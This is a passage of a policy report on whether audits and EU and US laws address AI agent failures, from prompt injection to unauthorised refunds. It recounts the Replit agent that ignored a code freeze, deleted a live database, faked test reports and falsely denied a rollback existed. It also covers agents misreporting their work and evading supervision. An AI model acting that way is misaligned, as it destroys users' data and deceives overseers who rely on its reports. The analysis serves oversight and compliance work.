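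If auditors find no evidence that a required process exists, they record a major nonconformity and usually return to check the fix before the organisation gets its certificate. For smaller lapses, a plan to correct them is enough. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first two and a full recertification audit in the third. According to ISOReady360, a certification website, a surveillance audit takes one to two days of an auditor's time. In a visit that short, an auditor might spend an hour on the support agent or leave it until the following year.

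### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and US buyers of cloud software often ask for it. An accounting firm examines a service provider's controls against criteria for security, the only compulsory category, and optionally for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The provider describes its own system and writes its own controls to meet the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test samples to see whether the controls worked over a period, often six months to a year.

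A SOC 2 audit produces an opinion with a long description attached, not a certificate. The accountants list the exceptions they found, but a report with several exceptions can still carry a favourable opinion. The report also lists the controls that customers have to run themselves for the provider's controls to work. Many buyers skip this list, although it can include tasks as important as deciding who gets access.

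Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category most relevant to an agent that acts on its own. Its criteria cover whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, judged against what the provider set out to do. A refund for goods that were not faulty could fail these criteria even if nobody had broken into the system. But the category is optional, so a vendor can leave it out and still get a SOC 2 report.

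### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an AI management system structured much like an information security one, so a firm can run both with shared internal audits. The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the organisation must consider what an AI system's use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and society, as well as to the organisation itself. The standard also has its own annex of controls, including documenting a system's intended use, testing it before release, monitoring it in operation and keeping event logs.

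This is a better starting point for addressing harm that involves no attacker. A shop that had to write down its agent's intended use could record there that refunds are only for faulty goods, and would have a reason to monitor whether the agent complied. But the organisation chooses its own tests and thresholds. An auditor would check that the shop had defined tests for the agent and run them, but would have little basis for judging whether the tests were hard enough.

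None of the three audits certifies how a particular agent behaves. ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, is guidance and does not lead to a certificate. Other certificates, such as AIUC-1, are based partly on tests of an agent's behaviour.

The same limit applies to Google Cloud's certificates for its agent platform and Microsoft's for its management of Copilot. A buyer still has to check that each certificate's scope names the right product and, separately, what access its own staff have given the agent.

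### The deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. He was "vibe coding", or describing the software in ordinary language and letting the AI write it. The app had a live database of business contacts. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without permission, but it ran destructive commands on the database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

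According to SaaStr, the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. That explanation is hard to check, and an agent's own description of its motives would be weak evidence for it. The order of events is clearer from The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which follows Lemkin's posts day by day. On 18 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had lied about a unit test (an automated check on one piece of code). The agent then deleted the database. It said that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. The next day the agent broke another freeze, seconds after Lemkin had posted that nobody could enforce one.

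Some details remain uncertain, including what Lemkin's eleven warnings to the agent were about. SaaStr describes them as warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze, but The Register quotes his remark about them just after a complaint that the agent had invented a database of 4,000 fictional people. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised a refund and a postmortem.

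### Four ordinary controls

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 already contains controls for most of what went wrong. The table compares four of them with SaaStr's account of July 2025 and with Replit's current documentation.

| Annex A control | In July 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| 8.31, Separation of development, test and production environments | One database served both testing and live use | Each published app has a separate production database |
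| 8.2, Privileged access rights | The agent could change live data directly | The agent can read a copy of live data but cannot change the original |
| 8.32, Change management | The freeze was an instruction in the chat | Replit applies structural changes to the live database only after the user approves them |
| 8.13, Information backup | A rollback existed, but the agent denied it | Users can restore data, and have seven days to recover a whole database they removed |

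Separating the test and live databases would have prevented the loss by itself. Software teams have done this for decades so that developers' mistakes affect only test data. SaaStr admits it never thought the two would be the same database. Replit started rolling out the separation that weekend, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes it as a default for developers, then in beta.

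Restricting the agent's privileges would also have worked, even with a single database. A database owner can create an account that can read and add records but not delete tables. If the agent had been using such an account, its attempt to delete tables would have returned an error, whatever it had concluded from the empty queries.

The case most resembles that of the support agent in change management. In a conventional software team, a manager enforces a freeze by locking the system that releases code, so an engineer who forgets the freeze cannot release anything. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction the model could fail to follow, like the shop's rule about faulty goods. SaaStr says Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible and doubts that the new planning mode, in which the agent only discusses changes, would enforce one either.

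Replit's current setup still gives the agent an indirect route to live data. When a user publishes an app, structural changes the agent made to the development database carry over to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test them on a copy first. But if the agent has renamed a column, the user must confirm the rename when prompted, or the publishing tool drops the column's data. A user who clicks through these prompts without reading them could lose data.

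The backup control did limit the damage, because the rollback worked. Under Annex A, organisations should also test their backups regularly. One practice restore before the accident would have shown Lemkin that recovery was possible and roughly how long it would take.

These controls are the best answer to the claim that existing audits miss harm done by agents. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan et al., 2026) argues that agents may drift in their beliefs, manipulate one another or evade constraints, and that such behaviour falls "largely outside existing vulnerability taxonomies". That may be true of the taxonomies, but a control can stop an action even if no one has classified the behaviour behind it. A separate database protects live data equally well from a careless engineer, a hijacked agent and a confused one. The paper also recommends a strict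 divide between tools that read and tools that act, which is close to what Replit adopted. The Replit case provides no evidence about the paper's harder examples, in which groups of agents mislead each other or collude.

### Whose audit would have found the problem

An audit can miss the absence of a control that Annex A lists, because the standard applies to the organisation that seeks the certificate. Replit could have kept its own engineers' test systems apart from its live service, satisfied an auditor on control 8.31, and still sold its customers a product in which development and production shared one database. To find that flaw, the auditor would have had to treat the design of customers' apps as part of Replit's own security.

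An audit of SaaStr would have been more likely to find it, since the app and the contacts belonged to SaaStr. If an auditor had asked for proof of separation, SaaStr would have had to check how Replit stored its data. But few people prepare for an ISO audit before a nine-day experiment with an app, and Replit advertises to customers with no coding skills, who cannot be expected to know that they need a second database. The secure-by-design principle is more useful here than a certificate, because Replit could change the default for all its customers at once.

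### The agent's false statements

None of the 93 controls in Annex A requires a system's statements to its user to be true, but several make a false statement less harmful. For example, a written and tested recovery procedure gives people something to follow other than the agent's advice. One was available in this case. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that also reversed database changes.

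The agent may not have had this information. SaaStr says the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its answer could have been a bad guess, although SaaStr also accuses it of trying to conceal the deletion. Replit responded by giving the agent that documentation. This should help with questions about the product, but it does not obviously address the fake reports and test results, where the agent misreported its own work. The better safeguard there is to run the tests on a system the agent cannot edit and to read the results directly.

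ISO/IEC 42001 comes a little closer to covering agents that misreport their own actions, because it calls for organisations to test and monitor their AI systems and to inform users about them. A vendor could measure how often its agent misreports and set a limit. It could also satisfy an auditor with much less, such as a notice that the agent sometimes makes mistakes.

An agent's false statements can also turn a recoverable accident into a permanent one. Lemkin tried the rollback within a day or so. Someone who believed the agent might have started entering new contacts by hand, and a later rollback would have erased that work because it discards everything done after the saved point. False statements are a problem for auditors too, because they rely heavily on documents and on what people tell them. If an agent writes the test reports, sampling them may show only that the agent can write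 convincing reports.

### Yearly samples and weekly changes

An auditor's sample works well for a process that stays the same all year, but a vendor may update an agent's model, instructions or tools every week. The auditor sees a few of the resulting versions at most. A Type 2 SOC 2 report covers a period rather than a single date, but its sample still comes from events that happened under older versions.

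Replit's databases show how quickly a description can go out of date. Until 4 December 2025, Replit hosted development databases with an outside company, Neon. All new ones have since run on Replit's own infrastructure, and it has been moving existing apps across one by one. Under the older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the accident. An auditor who checked a few new apps in the meantime would have seen properly separated databases and could easily have missed the older shared ones.

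Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. Suppose the shop issues 10,000 refunds a year and 40 of them are unsanctioned. An auditor who examines 25 refunds at random has about a 10% chance of picking any of the 40. The auditor would then have to notice something wrong with a payment that was under the limit and accurately logged.

When software enforces a control, such as the $200 refund limit, one test can be better evidence than a large sample of old tickets. An auditor could therefore spend less time reviewing tickets and more time checking who can change the limits, and could ask the shop to repeat the tests automatically after every update. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 both allow this, but neither requires such frequent testing.

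### How much of an agent's trail its logs preserve

Even a perfect audit sample can mislead if its records are incomplete. Chu's survey of agent security cites a study in which every agent framework lost at least 30% of the "causal audit evidence", meaning the records needed to reconstruct why an agent acted as it did, under normal conditions. Chu attributes the study to Garcia and colleagues, but the bibliography entry is for a different work by different people.

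That work is *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which presents a tool that scans an agent's code and settings for security flaws before the agent runs. The tool found 40 of 42 known flaws in a set of test samples, with six false alarms. *Agent Audit* does not measure lost log evidence, so the 30% figure has no support in the source given for it. Two nearby entries in Chu's bibliography also have different authors from those named in the text. Nobody should use the 30% figure in a risk assessment or a sales pitch unless the original study is found.

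Better evidence exists, though it is limited. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, took one worked example from each of six widely used formats for recording what agents do, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. For each example, Solozobov checked whether an investigator could recover seven things:

- the inputs the agent received
- the policy it was acting under
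- the identity of whoever was operating it
- its authorisation
- its reasoning
- the action it took
- the state of the system afterwards

The six formats scored between 42.9% and 85.7%. All of them preserved the action, three had no record of the policy, and none preserved the model's reasoning in a usable form. The examples were short and made by hand, and only one person classified them, so the scores don't measure how much evidence real companies lose. But they suggest that a company's choice of logging format can determine which questions an auditor can answer.

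Solozobov also tried to reconstruct the Replit deletion from public reports, and could recover the command and its operator but not the policy in force at the time, the authorisation or the reasoning. Replit's internal logs may contain more.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why a missing field matters more than a low score suggests. They consider rules that a computer could check against a log, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Each check shows that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log is inconclusive. They prove that if a rule depends on information missing from all the relevant records, the log is always inconclusive, no matter how many other records are added.

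The shop's refund rule is an example. The payment log holds the order number, amount and time of each refund, but not the condition of the goods, so an auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether any of the 40 refunds broke the policy. The shop would need to record a reason and some proof with each refund, starting before the refunds happened. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) warns that nobody can faithfully recover evidence that the system failed to record. In their experiments, however, Nian and colleagues could partly recover information about responsibility when ordinary logs were missing.

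Missing approvals are another common problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which an automatic checker replayed existing records of agents' actions. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could do little more than flag risky types of action. It could not have established whether a manager approved a payment before or after the agent made it, a kind of question SOC 2 auditors routinely ask.

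Much of this is easy to fix. Nian and colleagues tested software that checks each action before it happens and writes a record that nobody can alter unnoticed, and it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and asks the firms that deploy agents to protect those logs from tampering. An ordinary software team could do all of this except log the reasoning. Control 8.15 of Annex A also requires logs, but it lets the organisation decide which events are relevant. A firm can therefore pass with logs that are good enough for finding an intruder but not for judging an agent's decisions.

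### The support agent's audit

Suppose the shop obtains an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with the support agent in scope. The standard is meant for events like the injected leak. The shop would probably have listed the disclosure of customer data as a risk, and Annex A has controls for restricting access and preventing data leakage. If the leak happens anyway, the shop has to investigate and correct the cause, and the auditor will want to see that work at the next visit. The shop would not normally lose its certificate over one incident it handled properly.

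The same audit could also miss the unsanctioned refunds, because a risk assessment built around confidentiality, integrity and availability may not cover money that the agent was permitted to pay out. SOC 2's processing integrity category fits better, but SOC 2 is for service providers, so the agent's vendor would commission the report. The vendor could show that its software processed every refund as configured, and list the refund policy among the controls that the shop has to run. The shop has the best chance of catching the refunds under ISO/IEC 42001, provided that it writes the refund policy into the agent's intended use and then monitors refunds against that policy.

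An auditor who compares the agent's notes with the scaffolding's log of tool calls has a fair chance of exposing the false report. If 5% of closed tickets recorded a check that never happened, a random sample of 25 would include at least one such ticket about 72% of the time.

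## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is mandatory for manufacturers that sell in the EU, unlike ISO certification, which is voluntary. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, which includes many AI agents. The EU's AI Act also has a cybersecurity requirement for AI systems whose use it classifies as high-risk. An agent could fall under both laws, so the CRA lets compliance with its own requirements count towards compliance with the AI Act.

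### What CRA compliance proves under the AI Act

Article 12 of the CRA applies to products that fall under the CRA and are also high-risk AI systems. If such a product meets the CRA's essential cybersecurity requirements, it is "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) concludes that CRA compliance substitutes for AI Act compliance on the requirements it covers. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. A vendor therefore should not be able to ignore prompt injection just because the CRA's requirements do not name it.

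The CRA sets requirements for a product's security, such as safe default settings and access control, and for how its manufacturer handles vulnerabilities after sale. These requirements are stricter than ISO/IEC 27001, which lets a manager knowingly accept a large risk. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published in July, explains that a manufacturer has to judge risks against a legal threshold, regardless of its own risk tolerance or costs. If the available safeguards can't reduce a risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose.

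Manufacturers must also keep testing their products and review whether new threats require new tests. This would be useful for a prompt injection filter, which can pass old tests but fail against new attacks. Manufacturers generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model may find this hard to promise because it does not decide how long that model stays available.

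Article 12 of the CRA covers only cybersecurity. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, meaning that they keep working properly despite errors and faults. Other articles of the AI Act require risk management, good data governance, logging, transparency and human oversight. A vendor whose agent fully met the CRA would still have to meet these other requirements, which provide most of the AI Act's protection against harm that involves no attacker.

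### Which agents the laws cover

A vendor first has to determine whether its agent is a product or a service. According to Orrick, the CRA applies to software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run themselves. Software that runs remotely for users to access regularly falls outside the law. A coding agent sold as an extension for a code editor is therefore a product, while an agent that customers reach only through a web page may not be.

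Many agents combine installed software with a cloud service. If an installed product needs its maker's cloud service to perform one of its functions, the CRA treats the service as part of the product. The law could therefore cover the vendor's servers behind an agent app on a phone. The definition covers only processing that the manufacturer designed or took responsibility for, so it is less clear whether it includes a language model rented from another company.

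Whether the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk depends almost entirely on what the agent is for, rather than how it works. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and managing critical infrastructure. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents that process refunds under the Act's lighter transparency rules, unless the agents feed into credit or insurance decisions. A company that buys an ordinary agent and puts it to a high-risk use can take on a provider's legal duties. Vendors of general-purpose agent platforms can't predict every use, so they have to either block high-risk uses in their contracts and software or design for the strictest rules they can foresee.

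If both laws apply, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers cybersecurity as well. For certain products that the CRA lists as "important" or "critical", however, the CRA's procedure governs cybersecurity and may require an outside assessor. The AI Act's procedure still governs everything else, so one agent could need an outside assessment of its security while its vendor assesses its accuracy and human oversight itself. A product's core function determines whether it is on the list. Password managers are listed, for example, but a support agent that also stored a few passwords would not count as one.

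Most of these requirements don't apply to the shop's support agent as described so far, because the vendor runs it on its own servers and answering customers is not a high-risk use. The agent would come under both laws if the vendor instead sold it as software that the shop installs, and if it also assessed whether customers can afford to pay in instalments.

### Dates in force

The CRA entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

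Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. The rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They apply to high-risk AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which adds that lawmakers delayed the rules partly so that companies would have the necessary standards first.

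For a stand-alone agent, the two sets of requirements will start to apply nine days apart. Until then, Article 12 has little practical effect. Vendors can prepare in the meantime, but finished standards don't yet cover most of the work.

### The standards and their status

Both laws state their requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The table lists the main standards for agent vendors as of early December 2026.

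| Standard | Subject | Status | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 40000-1-1 and 1-2 | Vocabulary and general principles of product security | Published on 18 November 2026 | No citation currently expected |
| prEN 40000-1-3 | Handling vulnerabilities | Draft, with consultation closed in March 2026 | Expected to give a presumption under the CRA |
| EN 40000-1-4 | Technical security controls | In development | No citation currently expected |
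| prEN 18282 | Security threats specific to AI | Draft of May 2026 | Would give a presumption on cybersecurity under the AI Act, once cited |
| EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems | Published | Outside both laws' standards programmes |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI | Final draft registered in March 2026 | None |

The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* presents the EN 40000 principles as a way to make manufacturers' security work more systematic and auditable. But the Commission has no current plans to cite them in the Official Journal, according to IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*. A vendor that follows the principles may therefore improve its security without gaining a presumption of conformity.

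The standards organisations are also running late. In November the Commission extended the deadlines for all the CRA's product-specific standards, and some of the general ones, by a total of three months. Nannini and colleagues noted in April that most of the standards on technical measures were due only about six weeks before the CRA's main requirements apply. They expected any presumption of conformity to take another six to twelve months to confirm. In the meantime, vendors have to argue directly from phrases such as "appropriate level of cybersecurity", which give engineers very little guidance.

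None of the planned product-specific standards is for AI agents. The working group at ETSI, one of Europe's three standards organisations, agreed to exclude browsers with agent features from its browser standard. Nannini and colleagues explain that the technology is changing too quickly, and industry has too little experience with it, to standardise it. This is a sensible reason to wait, but waiting leaves the makers of these browsers without a standard for the feature that adds the most risk.

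The most relevant document for agents is probably prEN 18282, the draft in CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It defines direct and indirect prompt injection and covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to and limit attacks on AI systems. It also sets requirements for adversarial testing and criteria for judging the results. Only about one of the roughly 12 pages on measures covers threats specific to generative AI, though some of the general measures would also help against them. In Germany, the public could comment on the draft until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

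The draft standard defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It leaves conventional security to other standards and does not replace the rules on human oversight. If the Commission cites it, a vendor can use it to show that an agent resists attack, but not that the agent makes good decisions.

### No published map between the standards

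Nannini and colleagues found no published mapping between the CRA's general standards and prEN 18282. Different committees are writing these standards on different timetables, without formal coordination. The CRA's standards cover conventional weaknesses such as poor access control, while prEN 18282 covers threats such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. A vendor selling a high-risk agent as software needs both. They also found no mapping between prEN 18282, EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090, although the three standards overlap in subject.

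Limiting the support agent to the account on the current ticket is ordinary access control, but it is also one of the best defences against prompt injection. Without a mapping between the two standards, the vendor has to decide whether one test of that limit satisfies both, and an assessor may disagree. The vendor may repeat work unnecessarily, or assume that one standard covers a risk that only the other was meant to address.

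As of early December, no official body appears to have published a detailed mapping between the CRA and the AI Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's research centre have mapped the CRA's requirements to existing standards, but their mapping does not connect the CRA's new standards to the AI Act's. The draft of prEN 18282 includes a one-page annex on related standards, which leaves little room to compare individual requirements. In its July guidance, the Commission notes that the two acts overlap, and Orrick reports that future guidance may address how they interact.

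Firms with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate face a similar problem. Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 can't replace the quality-management standard being written for the AI Act, because it is for managing risk to the organisation, whereas the European standard covers risk to people outside it. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals. But the European standards bodies agree that it doesn't cover all of the Act's quality-management requirements.

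### The paper's method and its findings on agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* is a documentary legal study. Nannini and colleagues read the AI Act, the January 2026 drafts of its standards, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the proposals that became the AI Omnibus, and public information on the CRA's standards. They sorted agents into nine categories, such as customer service, recruitment and coding, and matched each category's actions to the laws they trigger. From this they built a sequence of compliance steps. They took their evidence of how agents fail from other studies and did not test any agents themselves.

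Most of the draft standards were confidential, so the paper could not quote them. Instead, it bases its account of what any standard would have to address on the AI Act's text. This approach is reasonable, but the paper's statements about what the standards will require are predictions. The finding that the mapping is missing is firmer, because it depends on what the standards bodies had published.

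One of its main conclusions is that a vendor should start with a complete inventory of what its agent can do, which data and systems it can reach, and whom it can affect. An agent that summarises meeting notes and one that ranks job applicants may have the same design, but the law treats them very differently. The inventory would also help security staff, who can't restrict an action they don't know the agent can take.

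The paper also argues that limits on an agent's powers have to be outside the model. Google and the six national agencies reached much the same view on security grounds, but Nannini and colleagues derive it from Article 15. They likewise argue that an agent may have learned in training to get around supervision, so its human supervisors need controls that do not depend on its cooperation.

The paper's strongest claim is that drift in a high-risk agent's behaviour may require a new assessment under the AI Act if the provider did not plan for the change and it affects compliance. Choosing from a documented set of tools is not such a change, but learning from customers after sale may be. The hardest cases are agents that find new ways to combine their tools or whose stored memories slowly alter what they do. The paper recommends saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and policies, and comparing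 its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the AI Act's requirements, and they describe this as the current legal position. Calling it current was premature in April, when the high-risk rules did not yet apply, and the Omnibus has since delayed them until December 2027 at the earliest. The reasoning is still persuasive, because a provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed will struggle to show that the original assessment still holds. Authorities have not yet decided how much tracing is enough.

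The paper also predicts that the planned standards will not cover delegation to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers while running. The support agent might have only the memory, but more complex systems could have all three features.

### Testing the reporting duty on the three failures

The CRA requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of their products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA through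 a single online platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the platform was running by mid-September.

Under the CRA, a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused it in someone's system without the owner's permission. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) gives the example of a login flaw that lets attackers read other users' data. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities is narrower than a voluntary disclosure policy, which also covers flaws that researchers find first. EchoLeak, for example, would not have counted as actively exploited even if the CRA had applied to it.

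An incident can be severe even if no attacker is involved. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes a severe incident as one with a severe impact on the product's security, for instance on the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. The main test under Article 14 of the CRA is whether the incident harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions.

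The injected leak meets both definitions if the vendor sells the agent as installed software. A malicious actor sent the email, the logs provide evidence of what happened, and the agent disclosed customers' data. The vendor would have a poor defence if it argued that prompt injection is a weakness of all language models and not a flaw in its product, because the agent had access to every customer's account. The vendor can treat narrower account access as the fix that starts the 14-day period, even though the model will remain vulnerable to prompt injection.

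The vendor has the duty to report, but the shop would probably discover the leak first. The vendor's 24 hours start only when it becomes aware, so a slow support desk could delay the warning to other shops that use the same agent. If the vendor hosted the agent purely as a service, the CRA would probably not require a report. Because the leak would involve personal data, EU data protection law could still require the shop to notify its national authority within 72 hours.

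The unsanctioned refunds are not an exploited vulnerability, because no malicious actor was involved. They are probably not a severe incident either. The payment software enforced its limit and kept accurate records, so the product protected its data and functions as designed. The vendor could argue that the agent made bad business decisions with permissions the shop had given it. A broad reading of integrity might make the refunds a severe incident, but a vendor would have little reason to adopt that reading.

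The false report is a closer case because the agent put a false statement into the shop's records. A single wrong note would hardly be severe. If the agent wrote thousands and the shop relied on them for its accounts, the vendor would have more reason to report the problem as a loss of integrity. Even then, the vendor could argue that the agent's security worked and only its output was wrong.

The reporting duty can extend to accidents that involve no attacker. If Replit's agent had been an installed product under the CRA, its deletion of a live database could reasonably have been classed as a severe incident, because important data became unavailable. The refunds fall outside the duty mainly because they harmed the shop's finances, not its data or systems.

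### What the AI Act adds when there is no attacker

In its original form, the support agent is not high-risk, so the AI Act requires little more than telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system. This disclosure does not prevent unwanted refunds or false notes. Nannini and colleagues identify this as a gap in EU law. The CRA can require such an agent to be secure, but it cannot require the agent to avoid harming people in normal operation, and the EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover software sold on its own. Rules on compensation apply only after the harm has occurred. The revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026, lets individuals claim for damage from defective software, but the shop is a company, so it would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

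The version that assesses customers for instalment plans is high-risk, so many additional duties will apply from December 2027. The provider will have to identify foreseeable risks, test the agent's accuracy, keep logs, monitor it after sale and design it so that people can oversee it. But the Act's risk management covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the $6,000 in refunds is a financial loss to the shop that threatens none of these. The accuracy requirement might help if the provider included refund decisions in its tests, and oversight staff might notice the pattern. The Act would not clearly require a person to approve each refund, because the oversight it requires depends on the risk to people.

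The risk rules could apply in full if the same shortcut harmed customers. If the agent learned that rejecting an instalment application closed a ticket faster than assessing it, applicants could lose access to credit for no good reason, and some groups might suffer more than others. The provider should have considered that risk before sale, and the shop would need staff able to question and reverse the agent's decisions. If the rejections breached laws that protect fundamental rights, the provider might also have to report a serious incident under the AI Act, even though nobody had attacked the agent and the CRA might not require a report.

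The false report would also matter more in this version. An agent might record that it had checked an applicant's income when it had not, and a human reviewer might approve the decision because of that note. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that the system's state showed were unfinished. They want logs detailed enough to reconstruct which tools an agent used and what data it retrieved. The provider would have to show the reviewer those logs alongside the note, because a reviewer who saw only the note could not provide the effective oversight that the Act requires.

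## US state laws that reward firms for following NIST and ISO frameworks

Several US states have passed safe harbours, laws that give a firm a defence in court or lower damages if it followed a recognised framework. In the EU, following a recognised standard can instead help a firm put its product on the market. The older US laws reward firms for following security frameworks but apply only to data breaches. Among newer laws on AI, Texas gives limited credit for following an AI framework, and Colorado repealed a broader provision before it took effect.

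### Ohio's Data Protection Act

Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018. It came out of a cybersecurity initiative by the state's attorney general. The law is voluntary, and a firm that ignores it only gives up the reward. *Ohio's Data Protection Act* (Burgess, 2018) contrasts this approach with new privacy laws in California and Colorado that relied on punishment.

The reward is an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true, though the defendant has to prove it. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a firm must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that protects personal information. The programme's required scale depends on the firm's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

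The programme must also "reasonably conform" to the current version of at least one listed framework. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171 (for contractors that hold sensitive government information). It also includes FedRAMP (the federal scheme for approving cloud services), the Center for Internet Security (CIS) controls and the ISO 27000 family, which covers ISO/IEC 27001. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 are not on the list. Firms subject to certain federal security rules, such as those for health data, can rely on those rules instead. The payment card industry's standard counts only in combination with a listed framework.

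The law's section on reasonable conformance contains only the list of frameworks and deadlines for updates. The Ohio State Bar Association points out that the law does not explain how a firm can show that its plan conforms. The law firm Vorys warned in a *Client Alert* that this may be difficult because many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would be easier to show a judge, but it would help little if its scope left out the system that failed.

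When the publisher of a listed framework issues a final revision, firms have one year to conform to it. NIST's planned overlay for agents may not trigger this deadline, because it tailors SP 800-53 without revising it. A firm could then ignore the overlay and argue that it still conformed to the framework. A plaintiff might reply that the firm's security programme also had to protect against "anticipated threats", and that by 2027 any firm with an agent should have anticipated prompt injection.

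The defence applies only to tort claims, which allege a civil wrong such as negligence rather than a broken contract, and only when the plaintiff alleges that poor security controls resulted in a data breach. Ohio defines a breach as unauthorised access to and acquisition of data that compromises the security or confidentiality of personal information and creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. Damaging or deleting data without acquiring it is not enough, so the Replit agent's deletion of a live database would probably fall outside the definition.

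### Texas SB 2610 and other states' versions

Texas offers a smaller reward, and only to firms that have fewer than 250 employees and hold sensitive personal information. Since 1 September 2025, the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) has barred exemplary (punitive) damages in lawsuits over a breach if the firm had a qualifying security programme at the time. The firm still has to compensate people for their actual losses. Many defendants would not have faced punitive damages anyway, because courts generally reserve them for conduct much worse than carelessness.

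The Texas list of frameworks is longer than Ohio's. It includes SOC 2 and ends with "other similar frameworks or standards of the cybersecurity industry", which might leave room for a future standard on agent security. The law also sets requirements by size:

- Firms with fewer than 20 employees need simplified measures, including password policies and staff training.
- Firms with 20 to 99 employees need moderate measures, including the most basic group of CIS controls.
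- Firms with 100 to 249 employees need to comply with a listed framework.

But another clause requires every programme to conform to a listed framework, whatever the firm's size, so a shop with ten employees can't be sure that passwords and training are enough. Mondaq's *Texas Provides Small Businesses With Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* finds a similar problem in the phrase "in this state", which could refer to where a firm is incorporated or where it sells. It concludes that the law does little to change the risks Texas businesses face.

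Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws that Provide Affirmative Defenses* (2024) describes how other states have varied the idea.

| State and year | Protection | Main difference from Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2021 | Defence to breach claims | Also covers claims that a firm responded badly or failed to notify people, but not if it ignored a known threat |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | Leaves liability for actual losses in place |
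| Iowa, 2023 | Defence to tort claims | Sets a minimum level of security spending |
| Oklahoma, 2023 | Defence to tort claims | Hospitals only, based on health data rules |
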